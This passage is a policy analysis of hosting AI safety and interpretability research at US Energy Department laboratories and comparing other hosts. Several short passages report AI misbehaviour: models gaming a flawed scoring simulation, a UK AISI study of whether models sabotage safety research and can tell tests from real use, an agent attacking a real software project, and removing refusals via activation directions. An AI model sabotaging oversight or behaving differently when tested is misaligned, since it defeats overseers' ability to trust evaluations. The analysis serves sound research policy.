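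These shares leave out work for other agencies, an omission that matters most at Sandia. Nuclear Watch New Mexico estimates that Sandia gets $1.6 billion a year from customers such as the Defense Department, the FBI and the CIA. With that money included, weapons account for 63 percent of Sandia's budget, other agencies for 29 percent, and DOE's science programmes for less than 1 percent. An AI researcher at Sandia who needs a sponsor is therefore far more likely to find one in defence or intelligence than in open science.

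The request would nearly triple Office of Science funding for computing research at two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, to a little over $9 million each. It would cut biological and environmental research from $39.3 million to $3.6 million at Los Alamos, and from $29.4 million to $6.0 million at Livermore. An interpretability team would probably depend on the computing account, so it might be well funded in 2027 while biologists at the same laboratories lost their jobs.

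NNSA's links with universities are also at risk. Its Academic Programs had $100 million in 2026, and the administration requested nothing for 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to authorise more than that.

A safety programme would be tiny compared with any of these budgets. At $10 million a year, it would be 0.2 percent of what DOE gives Los Alamos and 1 percent of what it gives Berkeley. A programme that small is easy to fund, but its resources are also easy to divert, especially when other work is urgent. GAO reported in October 2026 that NNSA had its largest workload since the Cold War.

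Promotion is harder to assess because nobody seems to have measured whether scientists who do open work at the weapons laboratories advance more slowly. The job postings that require AI scientists to help attract sponsors suggest open work might slow promotion. But Livermore has had internationally known climate scientists and astronomers, so open work there doesn't necessarily end a career.

### What the Genesis Mission is for

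The best guide to what DOE currently wants from AI is its list of national challenges for the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* describes 33 of them, each with a problem, a proposed AI solution and the agencies that would contribute. Twenty-four concern health, industry, energy, infrastructure or basic science. The other nine come under "Protecting the Nation from Emerging Threats":

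- three on designing, making and maintaining weapons and their materials
- three on nuclear threats, including tracing a bomb's origin and detecting secret weapons programmes
- one each on biological threats, software and space

None of the 33 is about the safety or interpretability of AI itself.

The closest match is "Software Understanding for National Security". It addresses the reliance of agencies and utilities on software whose behaviour nobody can verify, and aims to check that such software works safely "across all conditions". A safety researcher could say the same about language models, but the examples are ordinary programs, such as the one that controlled the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed patients with overdoses. The methods, reverse engineering and mathematical proof, work on instructions that a person can in principle read, whereas a language model's behaviour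 depends on billions of numbers. An interpretability team could apply under this heading, but it would have to interpret the description broadly.

Several other challenges mention interpretability as a desirable feature of a tool. The materials challenge calls for "interpretable, trustworthy" systems, and the nuclear power challenge includes plans to use explainable AI. Even the weapon components challenge includes the goal of letting engineers trace why an AI system chose a design.

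The weapons programme may need AI safety research more than most programmes do. In one proposed workflow, AI would invent and test new ways to purify plutonium and show scientists only the best options, which would shorten months of work to days. If the system had learned to exploit a flaw in the simulation that scored the options, the ones it selected might score well but fail in practice. Interpretability research could help detect this, so a weapons sponsor might pay for some of it, though the resulting papers would probably stay secret.

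The list has changed quickly, so DOE could add an AI safety challenge without waiting years for a new plan. In February 2026 the list had 26 challenges, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). One of these, "Streamlining Production, Removing Red Tape, and Ensuring Safety in the Nuclear Enterprise", would have used language models to automate safety analyses of nuclear facilities. That title is no longer on the list.

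One challenge may get a hundred times as much money as another, so the number of challenges doesn't show how the money is divided. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) counts 297 research projects at 369 institutions. Some of them may study how far to trust an AI system in a particular science, but a team that wanted to study deception in language models would have no obvious heading to apply under. The department's March call for proposals drew more than 5,000 submissions.

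### Information that is secret from birth

The second step, secrecy, has an unusual legal basis in the nuclear case. Government information usually becomes secret when an official classifies it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapon design is "restricted data" from the moment someone produces it until the government releases it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine.

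In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson consider how the law on restricted data might apply to AI. Someone who communicates restricted data intending to harm the United States, or with reason to believe it will be used for harm, can go to prison. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law.

The government tried to apply this doctrine in 1979, when the magazine The Progressive planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written the article from interviews and public sources. The government argued that the danger lay in bringing the ideas together for the first time, and a judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, and The Progressive ran the article. No higher court ever ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

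A language model does roughly what Morland did, combining facts from many public texts. Zhang and Henderson therefore think that a model that explained how to build a bomb could well be communicating restricted data. In their view, if a company filters a closed model, perhaps only the blocked answers are secret. Nobody can reliably filter an open-weight model once people download it, so the weights themselves might be born secret.

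If a team at Oak Ridge found that an open-weight model on Frontier could give accurate instructions for part of a weapon, the lab's ban on national security information might force it to delete the model. Any further study would move to a classified machine, even though anyone else could still download the same file from Hugging Face.

The law also limits what testers can publish. They can't print a correct bomb design, and even scores can reveal correct answers. Suppose a laboratory publishes ten yes-or-no questions about weapons physics. Two models agree on nine of them and differ on the tenth, and the laboratory reports that the first model got seven right and the second got six. Anyone who asks both models the questions can then tell that the first model's answer to the tenth is correct. With scores from more models, an outsider could work out more of the answers.

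Testers can keep the questions secret and publish only an overall result, as NNSA and Anthropic did with their nuclear classifier. But then outsiders can't check whether the questions were good. A high score could also show a would-be bomb-maker which open-weight model to download, so testers might have to withhold the score too.

An interpretability paper on the same subject could be riskier to publish. If researchers located the neurons that store a model's knowledge of weapons physics, somebody might use the paper to strengthen that knowledge or undo an attempt to remove it. A cautious reviewer at a weapons laboratory would probably block the paper.

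However, the born-secret rule doesn't cover biological weapons, cyberattacks or deception. Information on those subjects is classified only if an official decides to classify it. A laboratory could publish most interpretability research without trouble as long as it kept nuclear questions out of the experiments. That may take some care, because models are trained on much of the internet.

The Act also gives DOE a little power over companies. According to Zhang and Henderson, the energy secretary can subpoena a developer whose model is suspected of disclosing nuclear secrets and evaluate the model's outputs. DOE already has this power, but it is much narrower than what S. 2938 would allow, since it covers only nuclear information in what a model writes.

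### Six precedents

DOE and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, have hosted public science alongside weapons work for decades. These six cases are among the better known. They don't show how often such projects succeed, because people remember triumphs and scandals more than ordinary projects.

| Programme | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation health research at Livermore | from 1963 | Its leaders published criticism of their sponsor and lost funding |
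| Solar Energy Research Institute, Colorado | from 1977 | Deep cuts in 1981, but it survives under another name |
| Human genome research at Los Alamos, Livermore and Berkeley | from 1986 | Published openly, then moved to a joint institute |
| Climate-model comparison at Livermore | from 1989 | Open to outside scientists for more than 30 years |
| Low-dose radiation research, Office of Science | late 1990s to 2016 | DOE ended it, and Congress ordered a restart |
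| Roadrunner supercomputer, Los Alamos | 2008 to 2013 | A few months of open science, then classified weapons work |

The Human Genome Project is the most encouraging precedent. DOE had long studied how radiation causes mutations, partly because of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and it began planning to sequence the human genome in 1986. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) joined, and the formal project started in 1990. Los Alamos worked on chromosome 16, Livermore on 19 and Berkeley on 5. In 1996 the project's leaders agreed that laboratories should release new DNA sequences within about a day. In 1997 DOE combined its three groups in the Joint Genome Institute, which is now based in Berkeley and still serves outside scientists.

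Some drift did follow, as Livermore and Los Alamos used their skill with DNA to build a system for detecting biological attacks, which they deployed at the 2002 Winter Olympics. But this added to the public programme rather than replacing it, and few people would object to it. The human chromosomes that the genome groups were sequencing were also not secret, an advantage that AI researchers might lack.

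The Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison at Livermore has collected results from climate models around the world, put them in a common format and let anyone compare them. A public programme for AI models could work similarly. The Livermore programme's staff have also published politically awkward findings. Ben Santer, a scientist there, was a lead author of the chapter in a 1995 United Nations report that found a discernible human influence on the climate. Critics attacked him personally, but he stayed at Livermore until 2021.

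The programme has depended on the biological and environmental account, which the 2027 request would cut by four fifths at Livermore. The administration's hostility to climate research explains the cut better than weapons work does. Weapons work is an unlikely reason because the cut would save about $23 million, while Livermore's weapons funding would rise by $542 million.

The case of John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin is a closer parallel to AI safety, because they studied the dangers of a technology that their sponsor was promoting. In 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Gofman to set up a biomedical division at Livermore to study the effects of radiation on health. Six years later, he and Tamplin argued that the limit on public exposure should be ten times lower. The commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, disputed their figures. Tamplin then lost most of his staff.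 Gofman lost the funding for his research on chromosomes and cancer, and left Livermore in 1973. They called the cuts retaliation, which the commission denied.

DOE now promotes AI as energetically as the commission promoted reactors, and its partner companies have a great deal to lose. A team that found a serious fault in a partner's model could end up in Gofman's position at any DOE laboratory, including those that do no weapons work.

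The low-dose programme, a similar but smaller case, studied whether small amounts of radiation are harmful. DOE ended it in 2016 after moving money to other biological research, not to a weapons programme. Staff of a House committee accused DOE managers of punishing an official for speaking too freely to Congress about the programme. In 2018 Congress passed a law requiring DOE to revive the research.

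President Reagan's administration had different ideas about energy, so it removed the solar institute's director in 1981 and cut the institute's staff and budget heavily. Weapons designers did not take over there either. The institute is now the National Laboratory of the Rockies, and the 2027 budget request would cut its funding by 52 percent, from $510 million to $246 million.

Only Roadrunner clearly fits the worry that weapons work would redirect safety research. Los Alamos let scientists use the new machine for unclassified projects while it was being tested, then moved it to a classified network. This was planned from the start because the weapons programme had paid for the machine. El Capitan followed the same path in 2025, and so did Venado. A safety programme that relied on spare time on a new weapons machine would lose access after a few months.

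The six cases suggest that DOE's public science has suffered more often from a change of president or an embarrassed sponsor than from weapons work. The exception is access to computers, because the weapons programme owns them and eventually wants them back.

### Separate laboratories and useful secrets

Supporters of public hosting can reply that the programme doesn't have to be at a weapons laboratory. Weapons work accounts for 1.4 percent of Argonne's DOE funding in 2026, so the laboratory has little reason to move its AI researchers to warhead design. Frontier and Lux can't hold classified weapons data, and that restriction is a better safeguard against redirecting safety research than a manager's promise.

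The reply is largely right, but the Genesis Mission blurs the boundary somewhat by putting weapon design and open science in one programme. That programme has half of Lux's time. Weapons scientists couldn't run a classified design on Lux, but they might develop the software there on an unclassified stand-in and then use it on their classified systems. Separation also doesn't protect open science from budget cuts. The 2027 request would cut funding for the laboratories best suited to a public programme and increase it for the least suitable ones.

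Another reply is that national-security testing is valuable safety work, so some shift toward it would be no loss. The nuclear classifier, for example, was meant to stop chatbots from helping to build a bomb. A laboratory that achieves this has protected the public even if the public never sees the test.

But a security customer may want the opposite of what the public wants from the same research. Suppose a team finds the direction in a model's activations that makes it refuse harmful requests. A company could use the finding to make refusals harder to remove, while a military customer that wants a model to refuse as little as possible could use it to remove them. A study of how a model finds flaws in software also helps both the people who fix the flaws and the people who exploit them. If the work is classified, the customer decides how to use it, without the outside debate that publication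 would at least allow.

A country could reasonably want both secret testing and public research, with separate staff and budgets so that an urgent request from NNSA doesn't take the public programme's people and money for six months.

### Safeguards and whether they have held

The Human Genome Project is a useful model for a protected budget. DOE set aside about 3 percent of its genome money, and NIH about 5 percent, for research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications. The arrangement lasted throughout the project. Critics complained that the studies had little influence on policy, but the money wasn't diverted to sequencing. Three percent of the Genesis Mission's $293 million call would be $8.8 million, more than enough to pay ten interpretability researchers at Anthropic's rates.

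A separate budget line makes it visible when money is taken from a programme, but does not prevent it. Biological research has its own line at Los Alamos, and the administration still proposed to cut it by 91 percent. Congress can reject such cuts, as the House committee has largely done for the Office of Science as a whole. A line in an appropriations act would protect a programme better than a director's promise, because managers generally need permission to move large sums out of it, but it would still need renewal every year.

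The government's record on letting researchers publish is mixed. Since 1985, under a directive from President Reagan, its policy has been to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to use classification when it needs to control them. Livermore's climate scientists and the genome groups published freely under that policy. But officials have also used secrecy to avoid embarrassment. In a 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to keep secret any documents that described experiments on people and might lead to bad publicity or lawsuits. The public learned of the memo decades later.

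Executive Order 13526, from 2009, forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. An outsider can't easily tell when someone breaks that rule, because the evidence is secret. A better agreement for AI research would at least let people know when a result was missing. It would require the laboratory to announce each study before it starts, give reviewers a deadline, and report publicly if they block a paper.

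Outside review worked fairly well in Gofman's case, though it came too late to save his funding. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that radiation at the permitted limit would cause fewer cancer deaths than he and Tamplin had calculated, but agreed that the limit was unnecessarily high. The committee could say so because the Atomic Energy Commission didn't employ its members.

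DOE's own advisory committees are less secure. In 2025, DOE replaced six of them, including the one on computing, with a single committee for the whole Office of Science. According to the Congressional Research Service, one Senate bill would also end a legal requirement for the old nuclear science committee to review DOE's medical isotope programme every year. Reviewers of an AI safety programme would be harder to remove if the National Academies or a group of universities appointed them, and if they reported to Congress as well as to DOE.

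## Comparison: other public hosts for the same research

The faults of DOE's laboratories matter only if another public host would do better. The main alternatives are a university service for inspecting open-weight models, the Commerce Department's testing centre, its British counterpart, commercial cloud time, and research centres that work for the Defense Department. The university service already offers the kind of access interpretability researchers want, though on very little hardware.

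### Remote experiments through NDIF

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers read and change the activations of large open-weight models over the internet, free of charge. NSF funds it, Northeastern University in Boston develops the software, and the University of Illinois runs the GPUs. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how it handles an experiment:

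1. The researcher writes ordinary Python code on her own computer, using a library called NNsight.
2. NNsight doesn't run the code yet. It converts it into an "intervention graph", a list of operations that specifies where each one reads from the model and where it writes back.
3. Her computer sends the graph to NDIF as a text file.
4. NDIF carries out the operations inside a copy of the model that is already in GPU memory.
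5. Only the values she asked to save come back to her.

In one example, the researcher sets three neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a high value while it completes the sentence "The truth is the". The model then produces the opposite of its normal answer, such as "lie" instead of "truth". The experiment takes three lines of code.

Many people can share one loaded model this way without interfering with one another. Anthropic's internal tool for similar work runs whatever code a user sends, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. Sharing also avoids most of the waiting that a batch queue causes. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran models on their own GPU node, loading time grew almost in proportion to the model's size. NDIF instead added a roughly constant delay, and was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

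The service runs on little hardware. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one node with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and six nodes with four older A40s each. At 141 GB per H200 and 48 GB per A40, the 32 GPUs have about 2.3 TB of memory in total, the same as one Lux node. Even so, NDIF offers Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, and DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion. It labels both "warm" rather than "hot", which presumably means users may have to wait for them to load.

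The H200 node has barely enough memory for Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits, and not enough for Kimi K3.1 Pro, even at 4 bits. Retraining every parameter of a trillion-parameter model would take seven times as much memory as the whole service has. DOE's laboratories have plenty of memory, but their ban on DeepSeek would stop them from offering one of NDIF's two largest models.

NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used its service or its software, NNsight. Fewer needed the service, because anyone can run NNsight on their own GPUs. Even so, DOE's main competitions have no comparable record of supporting this research.

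Some evidence suggests that researchers needed the help. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored under 40 percent on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25 percent, although much better open-weight models were available. The team suspects that engineering difficulties were partly to blame. But some researchers may prefer small models because they are quicker to work with, and a bigger machine wouldn't change that.

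According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one. NDIF hosts no closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that a company could install the same software and let outsiders run experiments without giving them the weights. The company would have to limit how many activations outsiders could save, because the weights can be worked out from enough of them.

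### CAISI and the plan to enlarge it

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is better placed than NDIF to study closed models. In May 2026 it agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. It has also worked on open-weight models. In July, its British counterpart, UK AISI, published a joint assessment with CAISI that found Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. All of this is misuse testing rather than interpretability research.

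The centre is also currently weak. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one eighth of the British institute's budget. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to that office informally. For public research, the halt in publishing is the worst of these problems, because a bigger budget wouldn't necessarily fix it.

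CAISI's standing with the White House was already in doubt. EO 14409 gave the centre no role, and a source told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that it had to take down its announcement of the new testing agreements while officials worked out the order.

IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the 2025 AI Action Plan recommends for it. The centre had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, counting part of a loan, and the administration requested $27 million for 2027. In IFP's model, each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 29 of them and nothing else. IFP sets computing at 8 percent of staff and overhead costs, or under $6 million of the $84 million. That budget suits testing other organisations' models rather than running a large machine for outside researchers.

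A more ambitious plan from mid-2025 would turn CAISI into "CAISI+". The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that CAISI+ would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff, whose work would include interpretability, alignment, and emergency assessments for the president.

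The memo suggests that 128 to 512 GPUs would be enough, or 3 to 13 percent of the number in Lux. At an assumed $50,000 per GPU, including servers, even 512 would cost about $26 million, less than a tenth of the upper set-up estimate. Most of the money would therefore go to other things, such as staff and an isolated facility secure enough for closed weights. The memo sets SL5, the top of RAND's scale, as its target and says that reaching it needs new research.

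For comparison, the memo estimates that a standard DOE supercomputing facility costs $400–600 million to build, and that Oak Ridge's costs $200–300 million a year to run. DOE has already built its machines, so it is fairer to compare CAISI+ with the added cost of a safety programme at a laboratory than with these figures, which make it look cheap. The added cost could be around $10 million a year for work on open-weight models. Studying closed weights would cost more, because Oak Ridge's open machines aren't secure enough for them.

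DOE's experience with protecting secrets may also be less of an advantage than it was. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology can now be used to build facilities that protect models from the most capable states. The design strictly separates the parts of the system and connects them with one-way data links. If RAND is right, a purpose-built facility could be secure without being at a weapons laboratory. It would run models rather than train them, which is enough for most interpretability experiments.

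### Britain's institute and a university's machine

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a larger budget than CAISI and still publishes. It also gets early access to some closed models. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) placed models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, in a simulated AI company as research assistants and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. AISI could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models, but not of GPT-5.

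The tests gave initial evidence that the new model was not inclined to sabotage. When asked, however, the model could tell the tests from real use, which makes its good behaviour less reassuring. Checking whether it behaved well because it recognised the tests would require its activations, but the study relied on transcripts. AISI had more access than a customer, but less than NDIF gives a student studying Llama.

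AISI can use public supercomputers that it doesn't run. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2026) offers researchers and companies time on Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. According to AI Tech Connect, Isambard-AI cost £225 million and has about 5,400 of the Nvidia superchips used in Venado. At 2 petaflops each in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips total about 11 exaflops, a little over half of Lux's peak. They also suit the field's software better than Lux's AMD chips do.

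Safety researchers have to share Isambard-AI with other users. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes the machine's work for start-ups that the fund supports, and those start-ups' needs may grow. American researchers can't count on access either, since a British government can always put British users first. AISI's accident in July, when an agent attacked a real software project, also suggests that even experts in AI safety need an isolated machine.

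### Renting from the cloud

The government could also pay for researchers to rent computing instead of building a machine for them. In the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), companies added their own contributions to $30 million of federal money. Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* (2025) lists $20 million in credits for Microsoft's cloud, $24 million of computing on Nvidia's, and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. A researcher can run an open-weight model on a rented GPU and record any of its internal activations, whereas the OpenAI credits provide only a model's answers.

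For a small team, renting can be cheaper than it looks. Suppose eight GPUs with enough memory for Mistral Large 4 cost $4 per GPU-hour. If the team rents them only for the 2,000 hours a year when it is working, it pays

$$8 \times 2{,}000 \times \$4 = \$64{,}000$$

At the $1 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, Lux would be cheaper by the hour, but its minimum purchase is far more than the four researchers need. A cloud company will rent them one node for an afternoon, so a cloud grant is probably the better deal for them.

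The advantage shrinks with larger jobs. A team that needs 50 nodes continuously for months would pay four times as much in the cloud under these assumptions and would have to do its own engineering. Donated credits also come from companies with an interest in the results. Microsoft, for instance, has a large stake in OpenAI's success and could decline to renew its gift after an embarrassing paper.

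### Research centres that work for the Pentagon

The fellow's proposal for defence-sponsored centres, mentioned earlier, is meant to fix a weakness in EO 14409, which lets the NSA both help write the tests and decide which models meet the threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu argues that an independent assessor should come between these two steps. Liu suggests four candidates: MITRE's national security centre, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

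The developer would give the chosen centre access to its model under a confidentiality agreement. The centre would test the model in an isolated environment, keep full logs, and report the model as above the threshold, below it or undetermined. The NSA director would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services in a similar way, where outside assessors examine a product and officials decide.

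Liu gives several reasons for choosing these centres, and they apply unevenly to DOE's laboratories:

- The centres have secure buildings and cleared staff. So do the weapons laboratories.
- They already work for the agencies in charge of the testing. Sandia does a great deal of work for defence and intelligence customers, but Argonne does much less.
- Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. DOE's laboratories are mostly in the same position, although AMD shared the cost of Lux and OpenAI has a partnership with Los Alamos.

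DOE's laboratories would be more independent of the NSA than the four centres, an advantage Liu doesn't discuss. The Defense Department sponsors all four centres and includes the NSA, so a centre would answer to the same department as the agency it is meant to check. DOE's laboratories answer to the energy secretary.

The Federation of American Scientists proposal gives a starting estimate of $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. The plan would need 38 to 58 staff-years for about 15 to 30 evaluations. Liu preferred these centres to CAISI partly because CAISI may be too small to finish a test within the order's 30 days. But the reports would be classified and would concern whether a model exceeds a threshold, so the plan would do little to help outside scientists understand why a model behaves as it does.

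The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded centre under the Commerce Department to advance the science of AI and its measurement. The centre could hire AI specialists from the start, but it would have to be built first.

### The hosts side by side

The table separates what exists from what people have only proposed. The security entries for existing hosts are rough judgments, and the DOE row covers only Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley.

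| Host | Hardware | Access to weights | Openness | Staff | Security | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE open-science laboratories | Over 4,000 GPUs in Lux, far more in Frontier and Aurora | Open models, except banned ones | Outside users can publish, but access is slow | Strong in computing, few in interpretability | About SL2 | Machines already exist; perhaps $10 million a year for a programme |
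| NDIF | 32 GPUs | Open models | Free to users with a US link | Interpretability specialists | Enough for open models | Small |
| CAISI today | Small computing budget | Early access to some closed models | Has stopped publishing | Small team of testers | Not public | $10 million a year |
| CAISI+ (proposed) | 128–512 GPUs | Open and closed | Mostly for government | 80–150 technical staff | SL5 | $155–275 million, then $67–155 million a year |
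| UK AISI | Time on Isambard-AI (about 5,400 GPUs) | Open models, early access to some closed ones | Publishes and funds outsiders | Large specialist team | Not public | About $80 million a year, plus the machine |
| Cloud grants | Whatever the grant can rent | Open models | Open to grant winners | The team's own | Enough for open models | About $64,000 a year for a small team |
| Defence centres (proposed) | Mostly still to buy | Closed, with the developer's consent | Classified | 38–58 staff-years | High | $30–75 million, then $20–50 million a year |

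NDIF and the cloud are better than a DOE laboratory today for small experiments on open-weight models. DOE's advantage is in work that needs dozens or hundreds of nodes, such as retraining whole models or training families of them. No host in the table currently gives outside scientists access to the internals of a leading closed model.

### Dividing the work

Different institutions can share the jobs involved in hosting, which are owning a machine, running the software, choosing the projects and doing the research. Britain has already split these jobs for a safety study. Geodesic Research, a nonprofit supported by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, did the research for *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) on Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol ran the machine and helped with troubleshooting. AISI granted the computing time, and according to the paper's acknowledgments,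 that grant made the work possible. The study needed to train models as well as run them, because midtraining is extra training between a model's main training and its final fine-tuning.

This is the closest working example of how DOE could supply the machine and let a body that knows AI safety choose the projects. The United States has some of this arrangement in place. In September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre for NAIRR, led from San Diego, to coordinate other organisations' machines and run a common user portal. By then, the NAIRR pilot had supported over 800 projects. However, DOE's contribution to the pilot has been modest, and the centre can't allocate time that DOE doesn't offer.

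More partners are appearing. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt among founding members of Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium* (2026) reports that the White House announced a regional computing consortium in October, but the consortium is too new to judge.

DOE also signed an agreement with the Commerce Department in 2024 to cooperate on AI safety. In a September 2025 update to *Under the NIST, the DOE and DOC Partner to Strengthen AI Safety*, Werner (2024) wrote that the two departments had begun introducing shared testbeds and joint red-teaming exercises. This would be a second working division of labour, but there is little public evidence of what it has produced.

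The CAISI+ plan would go further, although its supporters have described the division of work differently. The Federation of American Scientists memo would keep the most sensitive models in CAISI's own secure facility and send less sensitive tests to DOE's machines. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of the same memo by the think tank IAPS, DOE and the Defense Department would provide classified facilities for top-secret work. The IAPS version makes better use of the weapons laboratories than the memo's does, but worse use of Oak Ridge and Argonne.

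A simpler arrangement would be for Oak Ridge to lend ten Lux nodes to NDIF. Over a year they would use

$$10 \times 8{,}760 = 87{,}600 \text{ node-hours}$$

or 2.5 percent of what Lux offers, worth about $700,000 at the assumed rate. NDIF would have eleven times as much memory as it has now, enough to host Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16 bits and Mistral Large 4 at the same time. The software is free to copy, and Lux can already run permanent services.

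The two organisations would have to adapt NDIF's software to AMD chips and decide what to do about DeepSeek. Arranging user accounts would be harder. An NDIF user never logs in to the machine and sends only a list of operations, so DOE might accept a single account for the whole service. If it insisted on reviewing every foreign user, a foreign student could wait weeks for approval to run a one-second experiment.

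Dividing the work would also protect researchers somewhat from an embarrassed sponsor. If NSF chose the projects, a DOE official who disliked a paper about a partner's model could not reject the team's next proposal. The official could still take back the nodes, so NDIF would need an agreement that guaranteed access to them for several years.
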